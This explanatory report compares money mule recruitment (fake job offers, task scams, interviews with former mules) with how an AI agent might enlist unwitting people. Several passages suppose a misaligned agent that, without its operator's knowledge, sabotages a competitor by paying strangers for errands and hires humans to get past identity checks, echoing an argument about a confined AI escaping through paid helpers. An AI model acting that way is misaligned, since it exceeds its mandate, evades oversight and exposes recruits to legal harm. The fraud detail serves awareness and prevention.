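# Money mule recruitment as a guide to how AI systems might enlist unwitting helpers

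## How money muling works and why it is compared with AI hiring

A money mule moves the proceeds of crime for criminals, through a bank account, in cash or in cryptocurrency. Muling is a form of money laundering, which means moving criminal money around until it looks legitimate. Drug dealers and people traffickers use it as well as fraudsters. Some mules know what they are doing, but others answered what looked like an ordinary job advertisement and believe they process payments for a company. The UK government's *Money mule and financial exploitation action plan* (2024) gives a National Crime Agency estimate that mules launder over £10 billion a year in the UK, and reports that UK banks identified over 39,000 accounts in 2022 whose activity looked like muling.

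An AI system that can write emails and send payments cannot walk into a bank or sign for a parcel, but it could hire someone who can. That person might know as little about the purpose of the job as many money mules do.

### One payment, followed from end to end

In this invented example, a thief has stolen the online banking password of an American woman, Ellen. He logs in to her account and sends $6,000 to Tom, who took a job as a "payments agent" two weeks earlier. Tom keeps 10% ($600) and, on his manager's instructions, wires the other $5,400 to Carla. Carla also keeps 10% ($540). She withdraws the remaining $4,860 in cash and sends it through a money transfer service to the thief, who collects it abroad.

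Each of them sees a different part of the scheme. When Ellen next checks her account, she sees only a payment to a stranger called Tom. Tom sees $6,000 arrive from a woman he has never met, whom his manager describes as a customer. He also has an account number for Carla, who is supposedly a supplier. Nothing on his screen shows that a password was stolen. He can see that a company is running its business through his personal account and paying him $600 for a few minutes' work, but whether he finds that odd depends on what he knows about how companies handle money. Carla sees a transfer from Tom, a real person who did authorise it. But she has done this before, and a clerk at her bank has twice asked her what the money is for.

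Only the recruiter, the person who finds and directs the mules, can see the whole route. According to the UK government's *Money laundering-linked financial exploitation* (2024), guidance for teachers, social workers and others, the people who control a mule network direct its transactions while hiding their identities, and its members may not know one another. If the police reach Tom, he can give them a manager's false name and Carla's account number.

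The FBI divides such a chain into three stages. In placement, the money arrives in Tom's account. Layering is everything he and Carla then do to lengthen the trail. Finally, in integration, the laundered money goes back into the financial system and the thief can spend it like legitimate money.

Real chains vary. The criminals may split a sum into several transfers or convert it to cryptocurrency partway through. They may not need a stolen password, either. The inspector general of the US deposit insurer (FDIC OIG) describes schemes in which criminals talk victims into sending the money to a mule's account themselves. Some mules don't move any money. In a 2024 white paper for the fraud prevention group We Fight Fraud, Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed six former mules, including a young man they call Simon. He registered a company, opened a business account in its name and sold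 the login details to a launderer, who ran the account from then on. The pay was also worse than in the invented case. Kingston and colleagues report that mules who were paid at all got £25 to £250 per transaction. On a £10,000 transfer, £250 is 2.5%.

### Why thieves need other people's accounts

Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, explained why a thief who can already get into Ellen's account would share the money with Tom and Carla, first in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and then at greater length in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). The thief needs a transfer that nobody can reverse and, preferably, that nobody can trace. Banks have a strong reason to make both difficult.

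Banks keep password-only transfers reversible because consumer protection would otherwise expose them to false fraud claims. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it promptly, and many banks promise to refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly to an untraceable destination, a dishonest customer could send her savings to herself, deny having done so and collect a refund. For irreversible transfers, banks therefore require something that a customer cannot easily disown later, such as a signature, an identity document or a visit to a branch.

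The thief could try opening an account under a false name. When Florêncio and Herley wrote, that required a government identity document, a Social Security number and an appearance in person, usually in front of a camera. Banks also quickly froze accounts that received stolen money. If each false account lasted for five transfers, a thief with 1,000 stolen passwords would need 200 accounts.

Tom solves the problem because he has an account in his own name and will show his own identity card and sign. Ellen's bank can reverse the transfer into his account, but he authorised the transfer out himself, so he can't claim a refund. Once Carla has sent the cash abroad, it can't be called back.

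| | Before Ellen notices | After her bank refunds her and reverses the payment to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen | −$6,000 | $0 |
| Tom | +$600 | −$5,400 |
| Carla | +$540 | +$540 |
| Thief | +$4,860 | +$4,860 |

Florêncio and Herley conclude from sums like these that the thief really steals from the mule. The FBI insists that the money belongs to the victims. Both descriptions are true at different stages. Ellen's money leaves first, but Tom owes it once her bank has refunded her. He often cannot pay, which leaves the bank with a debt it may never collect. Florêncio and Herley guess, from a 2007 figure for fraudulent cheques, that banks recover around 30% from mules.

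They also conclude that if every theft uses up a mule, the amount of fraud is limited by the supply of mules, not by the supply of stolen passwords, which are cheap. This conclusion matters more for the comparison with AI. As evidence, they point to underground markets where sellers offered bank logins for 5% of the account balance or much less. They also quote an estimate from the network company Cisco that stolen logins might outnumber the available mules by as many as 10,000 to one.

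This evidence is only suggestive. The prices are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. They also limit their claims to US consumer accounts. Since then, the need to appear in person has become less of an obstacle. The UK guidance warns about accounts that people can open online or through an app, and the action plan mentions criminals who open accounts with stolen documents. Still, criminals would have little reason to keep advertising for real people with real accounts if they had an easy substitute.

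### What a mule knows

Police and governments sort mules by how much they understand. The FBI's *Money Mule Awareness*, a booklet from July 2019, sets out a "complicity spectrum", and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has taken it over with one change. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *Lived experiences of money muling*, a study by the polling company Ipsos for the Home Office, give these degrees:

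- complicit mules knowingly let illegal funds into their accounts. In the FBI's description they may open one account after another for the purpose, advertise their services and recruit others;
- witting mules suspect that something is illegal, or ignore obvious warning signs, and carry on;
- unwitting mules do not know that they are doing anything illegal;
- "unknowing" mules do not know that anyone is using their accounts, for instance because a criminal has stolen their identity.

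The change concerns the last two. The FBI groups "unwitting or unknowing" people together, while the Home Office uses "unknowing" only for people whose accounts have been hijacked. The British usage is more helpful here because it separates those people from people like Tom, who made a decision based on bad information. People whose accounts were hijacked made no decision, so their cases can't show us who accepts a suspicious job.

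The FBI and the Home Office also differ, to a lesser extent, on what the unwitting mule doesn't know. The FBI describes someone unaware that a larger scheme exists, while the Home Office describes someone unaware that the activity is illegal. Usually a person who doesn't know one doesn't know the other, but a student who lends his account to a friend of a friend may realise that somebody has a scheme and still think it is lawful, or lawful enough. People who study mules often have to ask which of the two a person didn't know, and the same question will come up about anyone who takes odd jobs from an AI system.

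People also move along the scale. According to a December 2021 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3's *Money Mules*), witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones. Carla may have started out exactly like Tom, but she went on after the clerk's second question gave her a warning, which makes her witting under the FBI's definition. Jeffreson and colleagues likewise treat the categories as a framework rather than as fixed types, since a mule's awareness can grow or fade over time.

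Whether a mule is labelled unwitting therefore depends on when somebody asks and who is asking, so any count of unwitting mules involves judgement. The support organisations that Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed would count even a mule who profited as unwitting if he did not know where the money came from or that moving it was illegal. Police officers and bank staff paid more attention to what an adult had understood. Kingston and colleagues doubt that an outsider can always tell whether a mule was unwitting. One of their interviewees, Jamie, spoke openly of greed and of buying Rolex watches, which sounds like complicity, but he was 15 when he started.

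### Why an AI agent might need people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser and a means of payment. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, often with no person checking in between. It can therefore post a job on a website, read the applications, pick somebody, explain the task and pay for the work.

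An AI agent lacks much of what the password thief lacks. It has no body, so it cannot collect a parcel or look behind a locked door. It has no legal identity, so it cannot pass an identity check, sign a contract as itself, or open a bank account in its own name. Its operator may let it use an account, though, and a cryptocurrency wallet does not require a name. The checks that block the thief were meant to tie each account to a living, identifiable person, so they block an agent too. Hiring someone is one way around them, and AI agents have already hired people in a few cases.

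Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the idea of an AI hiring people in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He imagined an AI with no physical means of its own finding a person on the internet whom it could pay or fool into doing a physical task. No system at the time could have done this. The passage was part of an argument about whether confining an AI to a computer would keep it harmless, and it contained no evidence about how hard such a person would be to find.

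Mules are evidence on that point because criminals have been looking for such people for years. The comparison relies on the person who reads the advertisement, who is human in both cases, so it does not have to assume that an AI agent resembles a fraudster. That assumption could be wrong. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, warned at length against predicting what an AI will do by imagining oneself in its place, and a human fraudster may be just as poor a model.

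### A criminal with an AI agent, and an AI agent without a criminal

Two situations can look identical to the person who takes the job. In one, a fraud network hands the recruiter's work to an AI agent, which writes the advertisement, interviews Tom and sends him his instructions. This is misuse, because the person directing the AI intends the harm. Ellen still loses $6,000 and the thief still collects the cash, so the evidence on money mules applies almost directly. The difference is in the recruiter's labour. Adam, another mule whom Kingston and colleagues interviewed, had a contact who won his trust by ringing him every day at the same time. An agent could give that sort of attention to a great many recruits at once. If Florêncio and Herley are right about the shortage of mules, cheaper recruiting would help a fraud network more than another million stolen passwords would.

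In the other situation, a misaligned agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it and hires people along the way, with no criminal involved. This could be less dramatic than Yudkowsky's scenario. For example, an operator might ask an agent to win customers for a business, and the agent might decide, without the operator's knowledge, to sabotage a competitor by paying strangers for small errands that together cause the harm.

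The record of money mule cases is a weaker guide here, because the agent might pay with funds its operator legitimately gave it, and the errand might have nothing to do with money. No victim like Ellen finds money missing from her account, no bank reverses a transfer, and Tom keeps his fee. In the fraud case, someone eventually notices the theft, usually within weeks or months. An errand for a misaligned agent may go unnoticed unless Tom, or whoever runs the website where he found the job, becomes suspicious.

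The question is how much we can learn from money muling about who would accept such work from an AI agent, who would notice that something was wrong, and what would stop it. In the invented payment, Tom accepted the work, Ellen noticed the problem, and freezing accounts would stop the next payment. Without Ellen, only Tom could have noticed, and he would have had only the advertisement to go on.

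## What recruiters' advertisements and fake job offers say

Tom is invented, but many real advertisements like his survive, mostly because a regulator, consumer group or security company copied them into a warning. Recruiters write in two different styles. Some pose as employers and offer a job with a title, a manager and flexible hours. Others post photographs of banknotes and ask to use someone's bank account. The fake job offers are the more useful evidence here, because an AI agent that posted work on an ordinary jobs website would look much more like a fake employer.

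### The fake job, step by step

The listings usually have dull job titles. BaFin's *Prime Office Hanau GmbH* (2024), a warning from Germany's financial regulator, describes a home-based job as an "administrative clerk, office coordinator and process tester" advertised on two job sites. Mimikama, an Austrian website that investigates online hoaxes, describes a listing for "back office employees" that also appeared on job portals. The recruiters offered flexible hours and prospects of promotion but were vague about the work. A smartphone was enough equipment, and the only requirement was an Austrian or German bank account. Nearly all of this could come from a real employer. The requirement is unusual because employers want a bank account to pay wages into but don't normally make it the only qualification.

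According to a Swiss federal police warning in save.ch's *Beware of overly lucrative job offers!*, some recruiters build websites for companies that have a proper entry in the commercial register. An applicant who looks up such a company will find a real firm.

The recruiter then holds a quick interview. In another case that Mimikama describes, the applicant fills in a form with a name, address and contact details, then has a successful interview by live chat. This imitates how a remote employer selects staff, and the recruiter never has to appear on camera or speak. An applicant who accepts an interview by chat would not notice if an AI agent were conducting it.

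The new employee then hands over identity papers and bank details, which give the recruiter what he needs to start work. Real employers need both for payroll, so the request comes when the employee expects it. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg (2025), the city's consumer advice centre, describes an employer who wants a copy of the applicant's identity card to "check" who he is.

The first transfer looks like a customer's payment. The employee receives it, keeps a commission and forwards the rest, much as a sales agent or a bookkeeper might. Some recruiters call this an escrow service, a business that holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, reports that recruiters falsely claim in such advertisements that it registers escrow accounts. The claim gives applicants an official-sounding reason for strangers' money to pass through a private account.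 The commission also looks like ordinary pay, though recruiters can also pay an hourly wage.

After that, the recruiter may want new accounts, though the "process tester" whom Mimikama describes starts with this step. The company supposedly checks how easy banking systems are to use, so the tester's first task is to open an account and document everything with screenshots. Companies do pay people to test apps like this. The supervisor calls it a "demo account", but it is a real account in the tester's own name. The supervisor also tells the tester never to mention being an app tester, which keeps the bank from hearing about the job.

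Mimikama reports that the German federal police have warned about a variant in which the tester gives the login details to the employer for "analysis purposes". The criminals then change the password and may use the account to collect payments for drugs sold online. This tester never sees any transfers, so he has even fewer clues than Tom.

*Customer Advisory* (2024), from the CFTC, a US derivatives regulator, describes work-from-home offers in which people set up bank accounts, move money and also convert dollars into crypto-assets. Luuk Bekkers's dissertation, *Recruiting money mules*, reports that recruiters in the Netherlands have begun to seek identity cards instead of bank cards, because an identity card lets them open accounts themselves.

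### A recruitment kit from 2013 and two websites from 2025

Recruiters can buy this material ready-made. In a post for IBM, Maor (2013) described a kit that a member of a Russian forum was selling to mule recruiters. It contained a website template, an administration system for the people running the scheme, spam emails to attract applicants and further emails to send to the mules. The emails to mules covered the stages of an ordinary hire (recruitment, registration, employee details), followed by money transfer, and some included requests for access to the mule's bank account. The seller had set up the kit for a fictional brokerage looking for "talented people", and the map on its website placed its headquarters on the campus of Moscow University.

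In the scheme Maor describes, a "financial manager" received payments from the firm's supposed clients, kept 2 to 10 percent and sent on the rest through a service such as Western Union. He does not say how many criminals bought the kit or how many mules they found with it.

Twelve years later, BaFin issued two warnings within a week about jobs of the same sort. BaFin's *ada-handelssystem.com* (2025) and *Prozesswerk.digital* (2025) both concern a work-from-home job as a "support agent for trading systems", and the German job title is identical in both, including the punctuation.

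| | Kit, 2013 | ada-handelssystem.com, 23 July 2025 | prozesswerk.digital, 29 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed employer | An invented brokerage | A real Nuremberg company, no longer in the commercial register | A real Bavarian company whose identity criminals had stolen |
| Job | Financial manager | Support agent for trading systems | Support agent for trading systems |
| What the employee does with the money | Forwards it through a payment service | Converts it to cryptocurrency and trades with it | Converts it to cryptocurrency and trades with it |

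The identical title suggests that somebody reused a text, but BaFin does not say that the same people ran both sites. One group could have copied the other.

The script has changed little. Criminals now use a real company's stolen identity instead of an invented company, and cryptocurrency instead of a payment service. The stolen identity holds up better when an applicant searches for it. Cryptocurrency makes the story more believable, since someone who works in "trading systems" expects to see money arrive and be converted into something else. An applicant could check BaFin's public database to see whether the employer has the authorisation that German law requires for this business, but a person looking for a support job from home probably wouldn't know that the work needs a licence.

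Ready-made scripts were already on sale in 2013, so an AI agent that writes good job advertisements helps a fraud network less than one might expect. The agent would save the network more by handling the conversations that follow.

### Offers that ask openly for a bank account

Recruiters on social media often don't pretend to offer a job. For *Recruiting money mules on instagram* (2023), the Dutch criminologists Bekkers and Leukfeldt used keywords from earlier research to find 43 Dutch Instagram accounts most likely run by recruiters, and analysed their content. *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2022), which introduces the researchers' later decoy advertisements, reports that most of the accounts promoted a luxurious lifestyle. Recruiters posted pictures of stacks or envelopes of euro notes and promised large sums quickly. Most saw no need to approach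 users, since users contacted them.

Some recruiters tried to reassure people by showing earlier bank transfers as proof that others had taken part, or by insisting that there was no risk. One promised income that was "WEEKLY and LEGAL". Criminologists call this kind of excuse neutralization, because it makes wrongdoing feel acceptable. Promising that a job is legal is also a warning sign, since an ordinary employer has no need to say so.

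*Part-Time Money Laundering*, an article by the internet security company Netcraft, shows similar profiles on TikTok and Instagram. The people running the profiles offered "money flips", posed as vendors for PayPal or looked specifically for people with French bank accounts.

These recruiters mostly say openly that the user supplies an account and gets a share of the money. Anyone who replies has therefore already accepted a strange proposal, whereas someone who applies for a back-office job may see nothing strange in it. So the number of people who answer an open offer is a poor guide to how many would take an errand that an AI agent posted as ordinary work.

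The two styles overlap, as some of the Instagram recruiters presented themselves as a safe and reliable company looking for partners. The search method may also exaggerate the contrast, because keywords from research on mules are likely to find accounts that use muling slang and miss recruiters who write like an HR department.

A larger count has a similar weakness. SecurityBrief UK's *Instagram posts fuel surge in money mule recruitment schemes* (2025) reports that the compliance firm AMLTRIX judged 23.98% of more than 2,300 Instagram posts to be likely mule recruitment. The firm took the posts from 23 hashtags it already considered high-risk, such as #moneyflipslegit, so the percentage is a poor estimate for Instagram as a whole.

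Police files contain details about recruitment that never appear in advertisements. Bekkers, Leukfeldt and Kleemans (2024) studied 15 closed Dutch investigations in *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime*. Bekkers told Belgium's Cyber Security Coalition in an interview that the networks he had investigated had up to a dozen core suspects but could have hundreds of mules. They nearly always began in one neighbourhood, and recruiters looked for mules in places such as parks and homeless shelters. In his dissertation, he also lists schools and metro stations, and reports that some recruiters applied pressure or threatened violence.

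An AI agent can't approach people outside a school or recruit through childhood friendships. If fraud networks get most of their mules through local acquaintances, a recruiter with only a website may recruit considerably fewer people than the size of those networks suggests. According to VU Amsterdam, recruitment through social media is increasing, although Bekkers still considers personal contacts essential to keep a network running.

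### Jobs that rob the applicant and jobs that use the applicant

Many fake jobs don't involve laundering. In a task scam, the recruiter tries to take the applicant's own savings. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) describes a system of chatbots and automated browsers that posed as job seekers and replied to such recruiters. The system found most of them through reports from the public. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers collected 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers, and 1,901 of the scammers responded to the system.

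The scammers typically claimed to recruit for a well-known company such as Target or Amazon and offered $250 to $500 a day for an hour or so of easy work. Some promised sick leave and maternity leave. A "trainer" then took over on WhatsApp or Telegram and had the applicant register on a website and rate products. The site displayed growing earnings, but applicants had to deposit cryptocurrency before they could withdraw them. The scammers returned the early deposits with a profit, asked for larger ones over weeks or months, and then vanished with the money. Pitumpe and Rahmati traced an estimated $12.3 million into 354 of the scammers' wallets.

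These scripts are as standardised as the 2013 kit. After Pitumpe and Rahmati removed names and brands from the opening messages, 600 were identical.

An applicant could hardly tell a task scam from a mule job at first. Both offer simple remote work, and both recruiters ask for personal details. But a task scammer takes the applicant's money, and the applicant finds out when a withdrawal fails. A mule recruiter needs the applicant's account or address and has a reason to keep paying for it, so the applicant may notice nothing until the bank freezes the account. Someone who ran errands for a misaligned AI agent would be in the same position as the mule.

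The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Employment Frauds* (2025) lists reported losses of $7.3 million in 2022, $49 million in 2024, and $46.5 million in the first nine months of 2025. These losses come from people robbed by fake employers. A mule who received his commission on time doesn't report a loss, so we can't tell from these figures whether mule jobs also grew.

Surveys can also miss mule recruitment. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 91 people through a university in India, 37 of whom had come across a suspicious job or internship offer in the past year. Respondents could class the offer as a scam with an upfront payment, a task scam or "other/unsure", with no separate category for moving money. The paper also says in one place that 16 of the 37 paid anything and in another that 4 did, so it provides no usable payment rate.

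A fraudster can also use a victim as a mule. Netcraft corresponds with fraudsters through invented characters, and one fraudster happened to be talking to two of them. When the first character asked for a British account to pay money into, the fraudster had none, so he asked the second for her bank details as a favour to a friend and gave them to the first. Task scammers may also need mules. Pitumpe and Rahmati found that scammers often paid victims $3 to $15 early on to win their trust, sometimes through services that verify identity. The researchers suggest that the scammers used stolen or forged documents, or mules with genuine accounts, but they did not observe which.

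Some recruiters want to use a person's home address. In a reshipping job, a "parcel agent" receives packages at home and sends them on. The packages often contain goods that criminals have bought with stolen card details. Google's *Money Mule Recruitment* lists such work among its warning signs, and the Swiss police mention parcel agents alongside financial agents. Netcraft reproduces an email that one of its staff received as a student, which offered part-time work accepting "company registration papers" for a courier to collect. Netcraft suspects that the envelopes would have held cash or other means of payment.

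The evidence on recruiting people to receive parcels is limited to a few warnings and a single email. The gap matters because taking in a parcel is the kind of errand an AI agent without a body would need a person to do, and no bank would be monitoring it.

In June 2026, US prosecutors and the FBI seized 13 internet domains that they say belonged to sham consulting firms. Hoodline's *Feds Seize 13 Fake Consulting Sites Targeting Cleared Workers* (2026) reports the government's allegations that the firms advertised generic analyst and consultant jobs, paid for research reports and pressed people with security clearances for confidential material. If the allegations are right, the recruits received real pay for respectable-looking work with a hidden purpose, and handled no stolen money or parcels. That is closer to what a misaligned agent might ask of people than anything in the mule record.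 But the recruiters wanted people with rare access, and they eventually had to ask for secrets, which should have alerted anyone with a clearance.

### How well a listing gives itself away

If deceptive advertisements had a recognisable style, a website could remove them before anyone applied. In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a style in 85,841 job advertisements, mainly from small Chinese- and Russian-language boards for work in the United States. They studied human trafficking, not muling, but faced the same difficulty of recognising a dishonest recruiter who writes like an honest one.

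Zhou and colleagues labeled an advertisement risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort website, and safe otherwise. They acknowledge that this label is a stand-in, since they did not observe any trafficking and a dishonest recruiter with a new number would count as safe. To test the label, people read 420 of the advertisements and looked for familiar warning signs such as vague duties, high pay or a request to move the conversation elsewhere. These readers found at least one sign in 239 of 250 risky advertisements and in 9 of 170 safe ones.

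Honest employers on informal job boards also write vague listings, and only 2,816 advertisements in the collection, or 3.3%, were risky. If the rates above held throughout, a moderator who removed every advertisement with a warning sign would catch about 2,700 risky ones but also delete about 4,400 others.

An AI agent could avoid the more obvious signs of a fake job by writing a specific advertisement at a normal wage. It would also have no history on escort websites for anyone to find. Fake jobs appear on larger platforms too. Google describes a criminal group, probably in Vietnam, that posts them on popular employment sites and freelance marketplaces to infect applicants' computers or steal their work passwords.

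### What the documents leave out

Recruiters' advertisements don't show who read them. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre (2025) reports that Meta removed about 29,000 accounts engaged in job scams from Australian Facebook groups after investigators shared intelligence with it. That figure suggests a large supply of fake jobs, but it doesn't show how many people applied for them. BaFin also doesn't say how many people applied to become support agents.

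The surviving examples are probably also less convincing than average, since an offer tends to reach a regulator or a hoax-checking website because it made somebody suspicious. A collection of warnings may therefore make deception look easier to spot than it is.

It is even harder to find out what applicants believed. tuenews' *Distrust job offers with super earnings* (2026) describes a young Syrian in the German town of Rottenburg who, while briefly out of work, found a customer service job paying €100 an hour with a supposed international finance company. He was meant to advise customers about Bitcoin, but instead he converted money for fraudsters through his private account or passed it on. A court called this "reckless money laundering", which in German law covers people who carelessly fail to recognise where money comes from. The wage should have made him suspicious, but we can't learn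 from the advertisement whether it did, so someone has to ask the people who took such jobs.

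## What recruits knew: interviews and surveys

Few researchers have managed to ask money mules what they knew at the time. The fullest British study is by Jeffreson and colleagues, which the Home Office published in July 2026. Their company, Ipsos, surveyed 208 people, 99 of whom said they had moved money for somebody else or let others use their account or card. It also interviewed nine former mules and eleven professionals who deal with mules: four from law enforcement, five from support organisations and two from banks.

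### Who took part

Nobody knows how many people in Britain have acted as mules, or what sort of people they are, so Ipsos had no way to draw a representative sample. It emailed 150,000 members of a research panel and advertised on social media, in two rounds between December 2024 and May 2025. Everyone who responded first went through a list of ways to make money and said which ones they would consider or had considered before. Some were harmless, such as a cash bonus for switching banks. Three amounted to muling, although Ipsos did not use the word:

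- moving money for someone they knew, in return for a fee;
- taking a work-from-home job that required nothing but a UK bank account;
- giving an organisation access to their account for £500 plus commission.

Only people who said yes to at least one of these three could take the full survey. The 208 were therefore open to such offers, so we can't apply percentages about them to the general public.

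The count of 99 mules is also uncertain. Ipsos asked whether, in the past five years, people had passed on money that somebody else sent them (for payment, as an unpaid favour, or because someone made them), or had let others use their account or card for payment. It did not ask whether the money came from crime, which many of them could not have known. A man who let his sister's wages pass through his account while she waited for a new bank card would count as a mule. Sixty-six of the 99 reported an unpaid favour to a friend or acquaintance, and some of those favours were probably innocent. Jeffreson and colleagues also warn that some respondents may have been fraud victims rather than mules.

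Interviewees were even harder to find. Ipsos contacted 159 people, of whom 73 engaged and 41 went through a screening call. Twelve were eligible and nine gave an interview. Ipsos excluded anyone who was under 18, still moving money or facing prosecution for it. It offered a £30 donation to charity instead of a payment, and 13 of the 73 declined for that reason. All nine said they had not known they were muling.

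| Name (changed by Ipsos) | Who asked | What they did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Fake employer | Received payments of £50 to £60 while working as a translator | Recognised her job in the Ipsos survey |
| Josh | Fake employer | Received money to send abroad, but never sent it | His parents told him to stop |
| Kathryn | Fake employer | Bought goods online with the company's money, then put in £40,000 she had borrowed | Could not withdraw her money |
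| Harry | Friend of a rapper he followed on Snapchat | Opened a bank account and gave the recruiter access | Bank closed the account |
| Claire | Friend | Forwarded two or three sums of about £15,000 | The requests stopped |
| Andrea | Colleague | Forwarded £300,000 | Bank froze her account |
| Suzanne | Friend | Let £2,000 pass through her account | The friend asked only once |
| Rachel | Former colleague | Let three payments pass through her account | Bank staff noticed an unfamiliar name |
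| Leanne | Abusive partner | Moved money once; he then used her account without her knowledge | She escaped from him |

### How they missed the crime

Linda, who had never been a contractor, looked up what contractors do and how companies usually pay them before she started, but she did not check whether the company was genuine. It offered her £10 an hour and wanted her to receive clients' payments, keep 3% and send the rest to her manager, who would supposedly deal with her tax. This seemed to fit what she had read. Josh, who had been out of work for a long time, checked even less. He sent a "product distribution" firm his passport, address and bank details without an interview.

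Checking the employer doesn't always help either. One interviewee researched the company and found nothing wrong, because the recruiters had cloned a real firm's website.

Linda's job also involved real work. She translated articles about finance and IT, and she assumed the small payments arriving in her account were from clients paying for the translations. Someone with more experience might have asked why clients were paying into the translator's personal account, but Linda had no earlier contract to compare this one with. An errand for an AI agent could look just as ordinary, because the task would be real and the pay about right.

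Many people with no stake in the matter also fail to recognise mule work when it is described to them. In March 2024, Ipsos asked 2,233 people aged 16 to 75 about "Aisha", who gets a job online as a money transfer agent and opens a new personal bank account on her employer's instructions. Only 41% thought this was illegal, while 30% thought it was legal and 28% didn't know. In a second story, someone "Harry" met online a few weeks earlier asks him to forward money, and 61% thought that doing so was illegal. The two stories differ in several ways, so the job may not explain the whole gap. Aisha's story also doesn't mention that the money is stolen, so "legal" was an understandable answer.

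Andrea, Claire, Suzanne and Rachel got the request from a friend or colleague and thought of it mainly as a favour or a chance to earn something. The friend or colleague usually said he had a problem with his own bank account. Andrea worked as a legal adviser and Rachel as an accountant, so both were used to dealing with rules or money. Andrea turned down a fee for moving the £300,000 because she was helping a colleague. Before Suzanne agreed, she asked her friend to phone her so that she could be sure it was really him. It was, and she kept £500 of the £2,000. She did not check the money itself. Linda's check had a similar gap, since she looked into the role but not the company.

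Recruiters also left people little time to think. Often only hours or days passed between the agreement and the first transfer, and until then the recruiter kept phoning or messaging, often every day. Claire received the first £15,000 within hours of giving out her bank details, and someone she had never met stayed on the phone while she forwarded it. Recruiters reassured people who hesitated. One sent pictures of their own passport. Kathryn's recruiter introduced her to a WhatsApp group of supposed employees, who told her they had been doing this for years. When her bank warned her about an investment, she was confused because she thought she had a job.

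Lack of money made people less careful. Josh said he took anything that came his way, and Claire was supporting two children with several part-time jobs. In the survey, 51% of the mules had been under severe financial stress in the past five years, compared with 34% of those who were willing but had never moved money. 60% of the mules had been victims of fraud, compared with 38% of the other group. But Ipsos did not establish whether the stress or the fraud came before the muling, and for some mules the fraud may have been the muling itself.

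Jeffreson and colleagues put much of the blame on ignorance, and report that 53% of the 208 had never heard of "money muling" or did not know what it meant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person can know that it is wrong to rent out a bank account without knowing the term for it. Also, up to 47% did know the term, and they too had said yes to one of the three muling offers. They may not have recognised the offers as muling, or they may have recognised them and been willing anyway. In the We Fight Fraud white paper, Kingston, Cooper and colleagues similarly report that 57.9% of first-year students in a small survey at Lancaster University did not know what a money mule was.

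### How they got out

Josh began to have doubts when money arrived but the products he was supposed to distribute did not. His contact evaded his questions. He went to the post office anyway, and was filling in the form for a Western Union transfer when he asked his parents for advice. They told him to stop, and he walked out. The recruiters then reminded him that they knew where he lived.

Linda had been translating for six days when she filled in the Ipsos survey, apparently as an ordinary respondent, and saw that the questions described her job. She talked to her husband and they decided to get help. Neither Citizens Advice nor Acas, the employment advice service, could help, but Acas sent her to the national fraud reporting centre, which told her to call her bank and the police.

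Josh and Linda were both drawn in by what looked like a job, and each stopped after an outsider or an outside document suggested another explanation. People who have nobody to ask can't get out this way. In the survey, 58% of mules said they had been isolated or lonely in the past five years. Leanne's partner had cut her off from her family and friends, and she believed what he told her about the transfers.

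In other cases, a bank intervened. Andrea learned that something was wrong when her bank froze her account and the police contacted her. Rachel was at her bank to discuss paying for her father's medical care when staff looked at her recent payments and saw that the money had not come from an account in her former colleague's name. The colleague gave her evasive answers, and she received only part of the £200 he had promised. Harry saw money repeatedly going in and out of his account but got none of it. He began to feel that something was wrong when he realised the recruiter had blocked him on social media. His bank then wrote to say it was closing the account.

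Claire and Suzanne never had to get out, because the requests stopped. Their cases don't fit what police officers told Ipsos, which was that recruiters use a mule until the authorities notice. In the survey, 36% of the activities happened only once. Thirty percent of the mules said nothing had happened to them as a result, 13% had lost a bank account, and 3% had faced arrest or a criminal charge. The sample includes innocent favours, which probably make muling look safer than it is. Still, someone who does one job and never hears from the recruiter again has little chance to become suspicious. An AI agent that needed one errand from each of many people would put them in the same position.

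### Most requests came from someone they knew

Ipsos counted 251 muling activities among the 99 mules, because many people reported more than one kind. In 201 cases, or 80%, the person who asked was a friend, relative or romantic partner. Another 10% of requests came from acquaintances. Only 10% came from people the mule had not known before, and in some of those cases someone the mule knew had introduced them.

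The innocent favours raise this percentage, because an unpaid favour to a friend nearly always begins with someone the recruit knows. But friends, relatives and partners still account for at least 73% of the count after removing all 66 favours.

In *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention*, Leukfeldt and Kleemans (2019) studied 14 Dutch police investigations into networks that stole from online bank accounts. Thirteen of the networks found their mules through people they already knew from the neighbourhood, school or a sports club, and one emailed job offers. In the white paper, Simon and Rich both handed over an account because a friend had arranged it. Rich assumed that a man he knew from secondary school would not cheat him.

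This limits how much of the recruitment job listings can explain. Online advertisements led to 9% of the activities in the Ipsos survey and social media posts to another 8%. Some of the emails (29%) and text or chat messages (24%) may also have contained job offers, but Ipsos does not report how many. Fake employers recruited three of the nine interviewees, a larger share, but nine people are too few to compare with the survey. If most mules agree because they trust a particular person, we can't use the number of mules to estimate how many strangers would accept suspicious work from a website.

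But Ipsos counted friends and partners whom the mule had met only online as "someone known", and did not report them separately. One support organisation described a romance fraudster who built a relationship with a victim online before asking for help moving money. Harry trusted a rapper he had followed for years and, as far as the study reports, had never met. An AI agent could spend weeks becoming someone's online friend, though it could not become an old schoolfriend. How much of the 80% it could imitate depends on how many were people the mules knew only online, and nobody has published that figure.

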